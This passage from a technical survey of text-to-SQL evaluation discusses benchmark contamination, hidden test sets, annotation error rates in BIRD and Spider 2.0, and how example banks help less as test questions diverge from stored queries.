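The trend by age is weaker evidence than four independent benchmarks would provide, because SParC and CoSQL use Spider's databases, so the comparison is in effect between one family of benchmarks and BIRD. BIRD had also been public for at least several months before any of the six models appeared, so its stable scores do not show that the models had never seen it. Safarzadeh and colleagues call the trend correlational and say that the benchmarks may differ in difficulty or in how people wrote them.

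GPT-5's rewording may also have made BIRD's questions easier. One original question is about schools "under the jurisdiction of the Elementary School District", which the database records as code 52 in the `DOC` column. GPT-5's version has "under DOC 52" instead, which gives the column and value needed for the query. If such cases were common, they could offset the difficulty added by unfamiliar wording. The effect would be smaller on Spider, where the original questions already tend to name the columns.

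Rewording the questions can also miss contamination, because a model that had learned a database's schema and typical queries would keep that advantage however the questions were worded. If accuracy falls steeply on reworded questions, the model may remember the original wording, but steady accuracy doesn't rule out exposure to the database.

### Low scores on old public datasets

Public availability is not enough to produce high scores. Most of the single-domain datasets are older than Spider, but Sun and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 did much worse on the older datasets. It had an execution accuracy of 70.9% on Spider's development set. With the same style of prompt and no examples, it averaged 7.2% on the eight older datasets, ranging from 17.6% on IMDB to 0% on Advising.

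The test questions for four of these datasets came from the 2018 query split, which could not keep them out of GPT-3.5's pretraining data. A model that had memorised the question-SQL pairs would have scored well despite the split, so the low scores suggest that GPT-3.5 had not memorised many of them, even though they had been on GitHub for years.

The 64-point difference between Spider and the older datasets does not measure contamination of Spider either, because the older datasets' unstated conventions and sometimes larger schemas had also lowered the scores of systems trained only on Spider. GPT-3.5's average rose to 28.2% when the researchers added five other questions and their queries from the same evaluation sets to the prompt. Much of its difficulty therefore came from missing information about the kind of query each dataset required.

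### How newer benchmarks keep test material unseen

Three newer benchmarks protect their tests in different ways. BIRD withholds its whole test set, Spider 2.0 withholds most of its reference queries, and LiveSQLBench releases new databases. The table gives the latest available scores for each, but they are not comparable across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What is held out | Training data | Latest score |
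|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 1,789 questions with their queries, on 15 databases | 9,428 pairs on 69 databases | 82%, best on the leaderboard in 2026 |
| Spider 2.0 | Reference queries for 426 of the 547 questions in the Snow version | No training set | 96.70%, best on one track in May 2026 |
| LiveSQLBench | Databases and questions that are new at each release | No training set | 40.2%, for a single listed model |

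#### BIRD

BIRD has 12,751 question-query pairs on 95 databases, which cover 37 professional domains and take up 33.4 GB. *LearNAT* (2025) lists 9,428 pairs in the training set and 1,534 in the development set, which leaves 1,789 for the hidden test set. Many questions come with a hint that explains a convention, for instance that "sodium-free" means a sodium value of 0. These hints remove some of the guesswork that made the older datasets difficult for outside systems.

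Hiding the test set keeps developers from training on its questions and queries, even by accident. Models may still have seen some of the data in its databases, since part of it came from public sources. Researchers also do much of their work on the development set, which has been public since 2023.

In 2026, Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* put the best score on the BIRD leaderboard at 82%, up from just under 70% in 2024. People score 92.96%. The company, which provides tools for fine-tuning language models, also reports that a fine-tuned version of the open model Kimi-K2.6 was the first system to match the human score, with 92.97% on a corrected part of the development set. The system wrote 16 queries for each question and chose one that gave the most common result. With one query per question, it scored 91.4%.

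The human score near 93% comes from the hidden test set, while Kimi-K2.6's score near 93% comes from 498 public development questions with corrected reference queries. Kimi-K2.6 may have seen these questions during pretraining. However, where the original reference query was wrong, the model would generally have lost a point by repeating it from memory.

#### Spider 2.0

Spider 2.0 is closer to a data analyst's work. Its Snow version uses the commercial database system Snowflake, and the databases in it average 812 columns. The reference queries in this version average 162 words and symbols, compared with the 16 to 18 that Su and colleagues give for the original Spider. Other versions use different database systems, each with its own variety of SQL, and some tasks require several rounds of running and correcting queries.

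The questions and 121 of the reference queries are public, so a developer could still train a model on the questions and schemas, but not on most of the reference queries. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* lists a score of 96.70%, so large schemas and long queries no longer prevent systems from scoring highly on at least one track.

#### LiveSQLBench

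LiveSQLBench tries to limit models' prior exposure to its test data by adding new material. One release has 600 tasks on 22 new databases. Another has 480 tasks on 18 larger databases, each with about 54 tables and 1,000 columns. The larger version also tests whether a model can follow business rules that change, so memorising earlier rules helps less than reading the current ones.

The protection is temporary. A release is new to models that finished training before it appeared, but later models may train on it.

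LLM Stats' *LiveSQLBench* page, which collects published results, gives MiniMax M3 a score of 40.2% on the benchmark's 600-task version. It lists no other model, so the score is a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### How many labels are wrong

Reference queries for new databases can also be wrong. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, found errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development set, and in 66.1% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries.

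*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), a longer paper from the same group, gives an annotation error rate of 62.8% for Spider 2.0. It used a version from August 2025, after the benchmark's makers had clarified some questions. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 ran queries on each database and reported any problems. Two researchers independently checked each reported error, and all four researchers discussed any disagreements. They then looked for similar mistakes in other questions on the same database.

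The table shows what they found. Some examples have more than one kind of error.

| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query misinterprets the schema or the data | 152 | 44 |
| The query or hint relies on wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one error | 263 of 498 | 76 of 121 |

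One BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. In Spider 2.0, a query about the weather near a given location swaps the latitude and longitude. Seven other Spider 2.0 queries remove quotation marks from the results although the questions don't ask for this, so a system that leaves them in gets no credit.

These rates do not mean that half of all scores are wrong, because a faulty query may still return the right result on the benchmark's data, and a system may interpret an ambiguous question the same way as its author. Other checks of BIRD have found fewer problems, mainly because they used different criteria. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a manual review of the whole development set. In *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026), experts reviewed only the questions where models' answers still differed from the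 reference after automatic checks. Li and colleagues, in *Know Your Context Bank*, used language models to remove queries that were wrong or broke a common convention.

| Check | Examples | Share with a problem (%) | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 | 52.8 | Any error or ambiguity |
| Arcwise, an earlier expert review | 498 | 32.3 | Errors found by SQL experts |
| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534 | 26.9 | Examples corrected |
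| *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* | 1,534 | 16.9 | Corrections to disputed examples |
| Li and colleagues | 1,534 | 10.2 | Examples removed |

The number of examples Li and colleagues removed depended heavily on their criterion. They had two language models check whether each query answered its question. At least one model reported an error in 331 of the 1,534 examples, but the researchers' rule for combining the verdicts removed only 97. They removed another 60 because of conflicts between queries.

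### What label errors do to a gap between benchmarks

Wrong labels can produce a gap that looks like contamination. Suppose that a system would write a correct query for a share *a* of the questions on any benchmark, and that a share *e* of the reference queries are wrong in a way that makes correct answers fail. If the system's own errors never match the reference, its measured accuracy is

*m* = *a*(1 − *e*).

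If a system is equally good on Spider's development set and Mini-Dev, with *a* = 85% on both, its scores can still differ by 11 points. An error rate of 3%, roughly the share of faulty references that Pourreza and Rafiei's sample implies for Spider's development set, gives a score of 82%. An error rate of 16%, the share of Mini-Dev's reference queries that researchers changed in one corrected version, gives 71%. For comparison, the gaps between Spider and Termite were 10 to 20 points on all but the hardest queries.

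Real errors would usually have a smaller effect, because some faulty queries return the right result. People also scored 92.96% on BIRD, which suggests either that the hidden test set has fewer harmful errors than the development set or that they shared the annotators' habits. The calculation still shows that researchers need to check the labels on both benchmarks before they attribute such a gap to memorisation.

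### Effects on rankings

Jin and Zhu also measured how label errors affect the order of systems. They took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They then ran 16 systems from the leaderboard on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems scored higher after the correction and four scored lower. The average system moved by five places. These are some of the largest moves:

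| System | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after the researchers corrected the benchmark. On 12 questions, it gained a point only because they had corrected the reference query, and CHESS's original query had been right on 11 of these. OpenSearch-SQL's score fell from 71% to 69%. In several cases, both OpenSearch-SQL and the annotators had left out the keyword `DISTINCT` and counted the same item more than once, so the original benchmark had marked its wrong queries as correct.

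The ranking on the 100 original questions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative. The rankings on the original and corrected samples had a correlation of only 0.32. However, 100 questions are too few to establish an exact order. CHESS gained a net 22 points on the questions that the researchers had corrected but only 19 overall, so it must have lost three points on the others. Differences of this size between systems may be due to chance.

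Shared mistakes also make contamination harder to detect. A system that reproduces an annotator's error may have seen the query before, learned the habit from BIRD's training set, or made a common mistake independently, and its score is the same in all three cases.

### Correcting the training set

BIRD's training data have similar faults. According to *LearNAT*, 425 of the 9,428 training queries do not run. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes BIRD-Platinum, a set of about 2,500 training examples that experts corrected. Before correction, 61.1% of these examples had at least one error. The SQL was wrong in 52.1%, the question in 26.2% and the hint in 18.2%.

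Experts made these corrections in two to four rounds, with help from a language model. When the model reported an error, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it found only 24.5% of the errors. Among the experts' first corrections, 16.2% failed a second expert's check.

BIRD-Platinum comes from the same group as the studies by Jin and colleagues, so the high rates partly reflect one group's standards. Li and colleagues provide an outside comparison. BIRD-Platinum's experts had corrected the SQL for 45.6% of the 1,821 questions that it shared with Li and colleagues' training data, and for 92.4% of the shared questions that Li and colleagues' automatic procedure had removed. The two methods therefore agree on many clear errors, although the experts also changed many queries that the automatic procedure had kept.

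Zhu and Choi fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-235B, an open language model, on BIRD-Platinum and another on the original, uncorrected training data. The copy trained on BIRD-Platinum scored 11 to 16% higher on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. Part of this gain may come from conventions shared by the training data and the test questions, because members of the same group had helped correct both. The same copy also scored 12% and 14% higher on two versions of Spider 2.0, which people outside the group wrote. The Spider 2.0 gains are better evidence that the corrections helped the model generalise.

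Zhu and Choi also found that a wrong query can return the right result even when the labels are correct. In a pilot training run, they rewarded Kimi-K2.6 if its query returned the same result as the reference, the rule behind execution accuracy. They checked the rewarded queries with a program that searches for small databases on which two queries return different results, and 32.8% were not equivalent to the reference. One rewarded query averaged the prices of individual books instead of the totals of a customer's orders. The results matched because each of the customer's orders contained only one book.

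### Conflicting queries in new benchmarks

Even when each reference query is defensible, the queries in a benchmark may follow different conventions. Li and colleagues compared queries on the same database and looked for places where two queries made different choices though the questions gave no reason to. In BIRD, for example, one query treats an account as eligible for a loan if its holder is the owner, while another uses the table of existing loans. A system can't match both queries unless it is told which definition to use.

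Among pairs of queries with some overlap, the researchers' program found possible conflicts in 0.8% of pairs from Spider's training set, 5.1% from BIRD's development set and 18.7% from LiveSQLBench. The LiveSQLBench figure is imprecise because it comes from only 203 pairs, and not every possible conflict is real. LiveSQLBench's queries are also long, so two authors have more chances to make different decisions. A model's low score on its new databases may therefore reflect inconsistent conventions as well as the loss of any advantage from memorisation.

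## Measuring how far a test question lies from the available examples, 2024 to 2026

Benchmarks with new databases test systems that have little more than a schema to work from. Most organisations that use text-to-SQL, however, have their own database and a stock of past queries that analysts have checked. Similarity between these queries and new questions is useful to them, although in a benchmark it can make the test too easy. An organisation needs to know how different a question can be before the stored queries stop helping. In November 2026, Li and colleagues at Google measured this on BIRD databases. Stored examples raised the accuracy of the language model Gemini-3.8-Flash by 22.2 percentage points when the question reworded a stored one, but by only 3.0 points when about three quarters of the question's logic was new.

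### Why systems use past queries

Many questions depend on knowledge that is not in the schema. *BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database of European football matches. To find the league with the most draws in the 2016 season, a system has to compare home and away goals and know that the database records this season as "2015/2016". Experts could write such rules down, but this takes time, and the rules change. A past query about draws or seasons already contains the relevant rule.

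*TailorSQL* (2025) presents a system that extracts common patterns from an organisation's query logs and can repeat the process every night to keep up with changes. *Leveraging Prior Experience* (2024) notes that examples from the same database as the question improve results because they reduce the model's "generalization burden". A database split deliberately withholds such examples.

Li and colleagues call this kind of curated collection a context bank, or here an example bank. A system can retrieve the entries most similar to a new question and put them in the model's prompt, or developers can fine-tune the model on the whole bank.

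Zhou and colleagues tested the use of past queries by treating BIRD's development set as an organisation's query history and creating 1,393 new tasks on its 11 databases. Each task reuses an average of 5.3 fragments of past queries. Their retrieval method found 83% of the necessary fragments, but only 36% of what it retrieved was relevant. With this method, the existing system DAIL-SQL reached 51.3% accuracy, compared with 40.8% using its own simpler way of choosing examples. Because every task depends on past queries, the benchmark does not measure how the benefit changes as questions become less similar to them.

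### Seen and unseen query structures in TrustSQL

*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) mainly tests whether a system declines questions that it can't answer from the database. It also divides test questions into two groups, according to whether the structure of the correct query, meaning its template, occurs in the training data.

The researchers first merged templates with the same meaning in ATIS and Advising. They then divided the questions in ATIS, Advising and EHRSQL into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and removed some templates from each part. This left 60% of all templates in all three parts, 20% only in the validation set and 20% only in the test set, so about a quarter of the test templates are unseen. In the Spider part of the benchmark, all test templates are unseen because the test databases are new.

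The table compares three systems on the answerable questions. T5-3B is fine-tuned on the training set. SQLPrompt gives GPT-3.5 eight similar training questions with their queries. DIN-SQL also uses GPT-3.5. Its prompt is adapted to each dataset, but it apparently doesn't search for similar examples. The percentages are calculated from Lee and colleagues' separate results for easy, medium and hard queries.

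| Dataset | T5-3B, seen | T5-3B, unseen | SQLPrompt, seen | SQLPrompt, unseen | DIN-SQL, seen | DIN-SQL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 70.5 | 16.8 | 92.6 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| Advising | 90.8 | 22.5 | 91.6 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| EHRSQL | 99.3 | 50.4 | 91.2 | 56.3 | 34.8 | 35.3 |

DIN-SQL was about equally accurate on seen and unseen templates in all three datasets, which suggests that the unseen templates were not inherently harder. SQLPrompt used the same model but scored 35 to 47 points lower on unseen templates, so most of that drop probably came from having no example with the right template. The gap remained among queries of similar difficulty. On ATIS, SQLPrompt scored 100%, 93.1% and 88.8% on easy, medium and hard queries with seen templates, and 58.3%, 47.5% and 40.5% with unseen ones.

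As with any query split, some unseen templates may be almost the same as a training template, so two groups are too few to show where examples stop helping.

### How Li and colleagues compare two queries

Li and colleagues' method, Context-Aware Testing (CAT), uses a graded distance. It first breaks each query into its author's decisions, such as what to count, which rows to keep, which tables to join and how to sort the result. A program extracts these decisions from the SQL. A language model then links each one to the words in the question that express it, or marks it as required by the schema.

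One of BIRD's questions asks how many schools in Amador have 9 as their lowest grade and 12 as their highest. Its query makes five decisions. The question asks for four of them, while the join is necessary only because the database keeps the information in two tables. Another question asks the same about Alameda:

| Decision | Amador query | Alameda query | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to return | Number of schools | Number of schools | Aligned |
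| Tables to join | `frpm` and `schools` | `frpm` and `schools` | Aligned |
| Lowest grade | 9 | 9 | Aligned |
| Highest grade | 12 | 12 | Aligned |
| County | Amador | Alameda | Novel |

A decision is aligned if it is the same in both queries. It is conflicting if the queries handle the same matter differently for no reason given in the questions. It is novel if it appears in only one query, or if the queries differ only in a value specified in each question. The county is therefore novel rather than conflicting.

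Let *ρ* be the number of distinct decisions in the two queries together, counting each matched pair once. The three scores are

*α* = (1/*ρ*) Σ *w*(aligned), *β* = (1/*ρ*) Σ *w*(conflicting), *ω* = 1 − *α* − *β*,

where each *w* is a credit between 0 and 1 for a matched decision. Here *ρ* is 5 and four decisions align fully, so *α* = 4/5 = 0.80, *β* = 0 and *ω* = 0.20. Two questions with the same query score (1, 0, 0). The two BIRD queries that define eligibility for a loan differently score (0, 0.33, 0.67), because the one decision they share, out of three, is in conflict.

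Li and colleagues measure distance with *α*, where a lower value means a greater distance. Compound divergence, the earlier measure, compares a whole test set with a whole training set, whereas *α* compares one question with one stored example. However, *α* does not distinguish new structure from new values. The Amador and Alameda queries share a template, so a system could answer one by copying the other and changing a word, yet a fifth of the logic counts as new.

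Comparing every pair of entries with a large language model would be slow and expensive. The researchers instead had Claude-Sonnet-5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash score a sample of pairs, using instructions that a human expert had helped refine over 14 rounds. They then fine-tuned a smaller model on 20,568 labelled pairs. On held-out databases, the smaller model's *α* differed from the label by 0.02 on average. This figure somewhat overstates the model's reliability, because the researchers discarded pairs on which the two larger models disagreed. In one sample of 112 real pairs, those two models disagreed on 41.

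### Generating questions at set distances

The BIRD-based test set, CAT-BIRD, starts with a bank of 1,501 checked question-query pairs on 14 databases. Another 559 questions on the same databases are held out to supply new logic. Gemini-3.8-Flash or Claude-Sonnet-5 takes a question from the bank and replaces a set share of its decisions, either with logic from a held-out question or with a plausible new convention.

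| Group | Approximate share of new logic | Required *α* | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | None | At least 0.70 | 397 |
| Near | A quarter | 0.55 to 0.85 | 200 |
| Middle | A half | 0.35 to 0.55 | 200 |
| Far | Three quarters | 0.15 to 0.35 | 100 |
| Uncovered databases | All | About 0 | 200 |

In the first group, the models change only the question's wording and keep the query. The last group consists of original BIRD questions on five databases that are not in the bank.

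Each generated question's query must run and return a result that is neither empty nor trivial, and plausible wrong queries must return different results. Two language models must both judge that the query answers the question. The scoring model must also confirm the question's distance from the source question and from about 18 of the nearest bank entries, and find no conflict with them. Of 3,074 candidates, 2,122 passed all these checks.

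Questions with more new logic also tended to be harder, so comparing the groups directly would have confused the effect of distance with that of difficulty. Li and colleagues first measured accuracy on the candidate questions without any examples. For the near, middle and far groups, they then selected 500 questions that had passed the checks, choosing them so that accuracy without examples was about the same as on the rewordings. They chose the questions on uncovered databases in a similar way.

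### How much retrieved examples helped

The researchers tested each model with the schema alone, then with the schema and three bank entries. For databases in the bank, they used the entries from the same database whose questions shared the most words with the test question. For uncovered databases, the entries came from anywhere in the bank. The table gives execution accuracy in per cent and the gain in percentage points.

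| Group | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, examples | Gain | Claude, no examples | Claude, examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 76.8 | 99.0 | +22.2 | 75.8 | 96.7 | +20.9 |
| Near | 78.0 | 90.0 | +12.0 | 76.5 | 90.0 | +13.5 |
| Middle | 76.5 | 87.0 | +10.5 | 78.5 | 86.0 | +7.5 |
| Far | 76.0 | 79.0 | +3.0 | 78.0 | 77.0 | −1.0 |
| Uncovered databases | 74.0 | 77.0 | +3.0 | 71.0 | 76.0 | +5.0 |

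The gains are easier to judge as a share of the errors each model made without examples. For Gemini, the examples removed 96% of the errors on rewordings (22.2 of a possible 23.2 points), 55% in the near group, 45% in the middle group and 13% in the far group. On a test made up of rewordings, Gemini with the bank would have seemed almost free of errors, even though it got about one in five of the far questions wrong.

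The examples still helped when half the logic was new. A query split would have classed many of these questions as having new templates, and its single score would not have shown whether the examples helped with only some of them.

### Fine-tuning on the bank

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-12B, on the bank. They trained the models on all 1,501 entries 20 times, until the models could reproduce the entries, and then tested them without any examples in the prompt.

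Fine-tuning can help simply by giving a model practice in writing BIRD-style SQL. To allow for this, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen on 1,501 entries from 14 other databases. They did not do the same for Gemma, so the fine-tuned Gemma can only be compared with Gemma before fine-tuning.

| Group | Qwen, other databases | Qwen, bank | Difference | Gemma, before | Gemma, bank | Difference |
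|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 54.4 | 92.4 | +38.0 | 71.8 | 98.0 | +26.2 |
| Near | 39.5 | 55.0 | +15.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 | +7.5 |
| Middle | 36.5 | 45.5 | +9.0 | 73.0 | 58.0 | −15.0 |
| Far | 40.0 | 41.0 | +1.0 | 65.0 | 62.0 | −3.0 |
| Uncovered databases | 46.0 | 48.0 | +2.0 | 69.0 | 57.0 | −12.0 |

Qwen's gains shrank with distance, much as the gains from retrieval did. After fine-tuning, Gemma reached 98.0% on rewordings, but its accuracy on uncovered databases fell by 12 points. Testing Gemma only with reworded bank questions would not have revealed this loss.

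Much of the drop on uncovered databases came late in training. After ten passes through the bank, Gemma scored 89.7% on rewordings and 67.5% on uncovered databases. Ten more passes raised its score on rewordings by about eight points and lowered its score on uncovered databases by more than ten. In another run, with a learning rate a quarter as high, Gemma reached 86.6% on rewordings after eight passes and lost nothing on uncovered databases. Fine-tuning on a bank therefore doesn't have to lower scores on uncovered databases. No copy of Gemma was trained on other databases for comparison, so it's unclear whether this bank caused the drop or whether any equally intensive training would have.

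### Where the Spider-based set departs from this

CAT-Spider has 953 questions and a bank of 1,833 entries on 42 of Spider's training databases. The table shows the gain from examples for the two larger models. For Qwen, it shows the difference between training on the bank and training on other Spider databases.

| Group | Questions | Gemini | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 314 | +14.3 | +18.5 | +22.9 |
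| Near | 200 | +7.0 | +12.5 | +14.0 |
| Middle | 149 | +2.0 | +6.7 | +8.7 |
| Far | 90 | −1.1 | +4.4 | −5.6 |
| Uncovered databases | 200 | +4.0 | +6.0 | −4.0 |

The gains again shrink from the rewordings to the middle group. Beyond that, Qwen did worse after training on the bank than after training on other databases. Examples also helped both larger models more on uncovered databases than on the far questions, although the differences are small. The 95% intervals for the gain include zero for Gemini in the middle group and for both models in the far group.

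The groups are also less comparable than in CAT-BIRD. Li and colleagues could not match the middle and far groups for difficulty because too few of the candidates that the models could answer without examples passed the checks. Without examples, Gemini scored 81.2% on rewordings, 73.8% on middle questions and 85.5% on the uncovered databases, which the researchers matched only by Spider's difficulty categories. CAT-Spider is good evidence that examples help less as distance grows, but it provides little evidence of the exact rate.

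### How reliable the measured decline is

The researchers tested Gemini-3.8-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5 on questions that these two models had written, and a model may find questions in its own style easier. This could raise scores both with and without examples, so its effect on the gains is uncertain. Qwen's gains also declined, although it wrote none of the questions, so authorship is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

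The flat accuracy without examples is a result of selection, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that selection can't have produced the decline in gains because they selected questions without looking at scores with examples. However, selection can still make the gains look too small. If a model answers some hard questions correctly by luck, selecting for correct answers brings more of these into the distant groups and raises the score without examples. The model may not get them right again when the prompt changes, which reduces the measured gain. The candidates in the distant groups were harder to begin with, so this bias would probably be largest there and would make the decline look steeper, though by how much is unknown. The groups also weren't equally difficult for every model, since the copy of Qwen trained on other databases scored 54.4% on rewordings but at most 40.0% on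 near, middle and far questions.

The far group has only 100 questions, so Gemini's gain of 3.0 points is a net difference of three questions. Each accuracy figure for this group has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The researchers ran each fine-tuning configuration with only one random seed, so they could not measure variation between runs. They estimate a standard error of about 4.7 points for the comparison between the two copies of Qwen in a group of 200 questions. The 15.5-point gain on near questions is more than three times that error, but the 9.0-point gain on middle questions is just under twice it, which makes it borderline.

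Part of the decline may also come from the search for examples. The system looked for shared words, and questions further from their source share fewer words with it. The model may then fail because it never received the most useful example. CAT-BIRD's results do not separate this from a failure to use the example.

### Separating retrieval from use

*MEM-SQL* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) introduces HARE, a benchmark of 1,600 requests based on 823 past queries from Spider, BIRD, Spider 2.0 and BEAVER, a benchmark of company databases. Each request has a label for what it keeps from the past queries and what it changes. The paper's system, also called MEM-SQL, stores whole query templates, reusable parts of queries, and links between business terms and columns. The table shows its average accuracy with six language models.

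| What the new request reuses | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole query, with the question reworded | 88.2 |
| The whole query, with new values | 77.7 |
| Meanings of columns and definitions of measures | 68.2 |
| An intermediate calculation, with new values | 39.7 |
| A join between tables | 31.3 |
| An intermediate calculation, in a new query structure | 14.8 |

Accuracy was 56.7% when a request drew on one past query and 29.7% when it drew on several. The system often found the right examples but failed to combine them. When a request needed a new structure and drew on several past queries, the system retrieved something from every necessary source 90.8% of the time, but only 9.9% of its answers were correct.

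The order of the rows reflects difficulty as well as distance, because Wang and colleagues did not match the categories for difficulty. Requests that reuse column meanings make up 143 of the 212 based on Spider, whose queries are relatively simple, while requests that need a new structure dominate those based on the much harder Spider 2.0. Across the whole benchmark, the six models averaged 37.1% without past queries and 50.0% with MEM-SQL.

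### Conventions in the examples

An example can affect an answer even if it shares almost no logic with the question. BIRD has one question about how many users obtained the Announcer badge and another about how many were awarded the Citizen Patrol badge. The first query counts badge records and the second counts distinct users. A user can receive a badge more than once, so the results can differ. A system can learn an organisation's preferred method from examples about other topics.

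Li and colleagues collected pairs of BIRD questions like these, in which both queries are defensible but follow different conventions. They gave Gemini-3.8-Flash about 17 examples from other pairs, each on a different database. A second test used 151 counting questions from outside the pairs.

| Examples in the prompt | 120 questions from the pairs (%) | 151 other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same convention as the reference query | 66.7 | 70.2 |
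| Both conventions | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| None | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| Opposite convention | 53.3 | 40.4 |

On the other questions, the choice of convention made a 29.8-point difference, even though the examples did not resemble the questions. This may be why retrieval raised accuracy slightly even on uncovered databases. The result also shows a limit of *α* as a measure of distance, since two queries can share no decisions and still follow the same convention.

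Conflicting examples can cancel the benefit of a bank. In a further experiment with 246 questions, the researchers gave Gemini the eight most similar entries from a specially constructed bank. It scored 75.2% when all entries followed the convention of the reference queries and 58.1% when half followed the opposite one, compared with 57.3% without examples. Li and colleagues cleaned the CAT banks and rejected any test question that appeared to conflict with a nearby entry. An ordinary bank, built up by many analysts over the years, may therefore produce smaller gains than the CAT banks at every distance.

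### Estimating accuracy without reference queries

All these measurements need test questions with correct queries, which an organisation may not have for a new database. *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FusionSQL, which estimates a system's accuracy on a set of new questions from how much they differ from its training data.

For each question and schema, FusionSQL takes the list of numbers by which the text-to-SQL model represents them internally. It then compares the lists for the training data with those for the new questions in three ways. One measure compares their averages and spreads. Another shows how unusual individual new questions are. If *φ*ⱼ is the list for new question *j*, and *μ* and *σ* are the averages and standard deviations in the training data, the distance is

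*r*ⱼ = ‖(*φ*ⱼ − *μ*)/*σ*‖,

and FusionSQL records the average and spread of these distances. The third measure compares the overall shapes of the two collections by projecting them onto many different lines.

A small neural network estimates accuracy from these measures. Pham and colleagues trained it on 30,000 samples from a synthetic dataset of 3.4 million question-query pairs, for which they could calculate the text-to-SQL models' true accuracy. The table shows the estimates' average error in percentage points. The third column covers ArenaCmp, which has GPT-5 judge each query and was the most accurate existing method they tested.

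| Training data and new questions | FusionSQL, five known models | GPT-5 as judge, same models | FusionSQL, five unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider to BIRD | 4.2 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| WikiSQL to Spider | 4.2 | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| SParC to CoSQL | 2.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Spider to SynSQL-2.5M | 3.7 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| WikiSQL to Spider 2.0 | 5.3 | 14.6 | 7.0 |

The unfamiliar models are ones that Pham and colleagues did not use when they first trained the estimator. They adapted it to each of these models with synthetic questions, without any correct queries from the new dataset.

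The errors are smallest for SParC and CoSQL, but these are the easiest of the five cases because they share Spider's databases. SynSQL-2.5M is not fully independent either, because the tool that produced it also generated the queries in the researchers' own synthetic dataset. The results for BIRD and Spider 2.0 are better evidence of how the method would work on an organisation's own data.

Distance alone is not enough to predict accuracy, so FusionSQL has to learn from many examples which kinds of shift cause errors. When models trained on Spider were tested on BIRD, accuracy fell steadily with distance, with a correlation of −0.89. In other cases, which Pham and colleagues call "distant-but-easy", accuracy stayed high even though the new questions were very different from the training data. A model trained on complex queries may answer single-table questions correctly even though they are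 unlike the questions it was trained on.

FusionSQL gives one figure for a whole set of questions and does not show which answers are wrong. It also needs the model's internal representations, which providers of commercial models often do not release. For older systems without such representations, FusionSQL took them from a separate language model, BERT, and the average errors rose to between 7.9 and 9.2 points. With errors of four to seven points, the method can warn of a collapse like the one Suhr and colleagues found on ATIS, but it cannot reliably choose between two systems whose accuracy differs by a few points.
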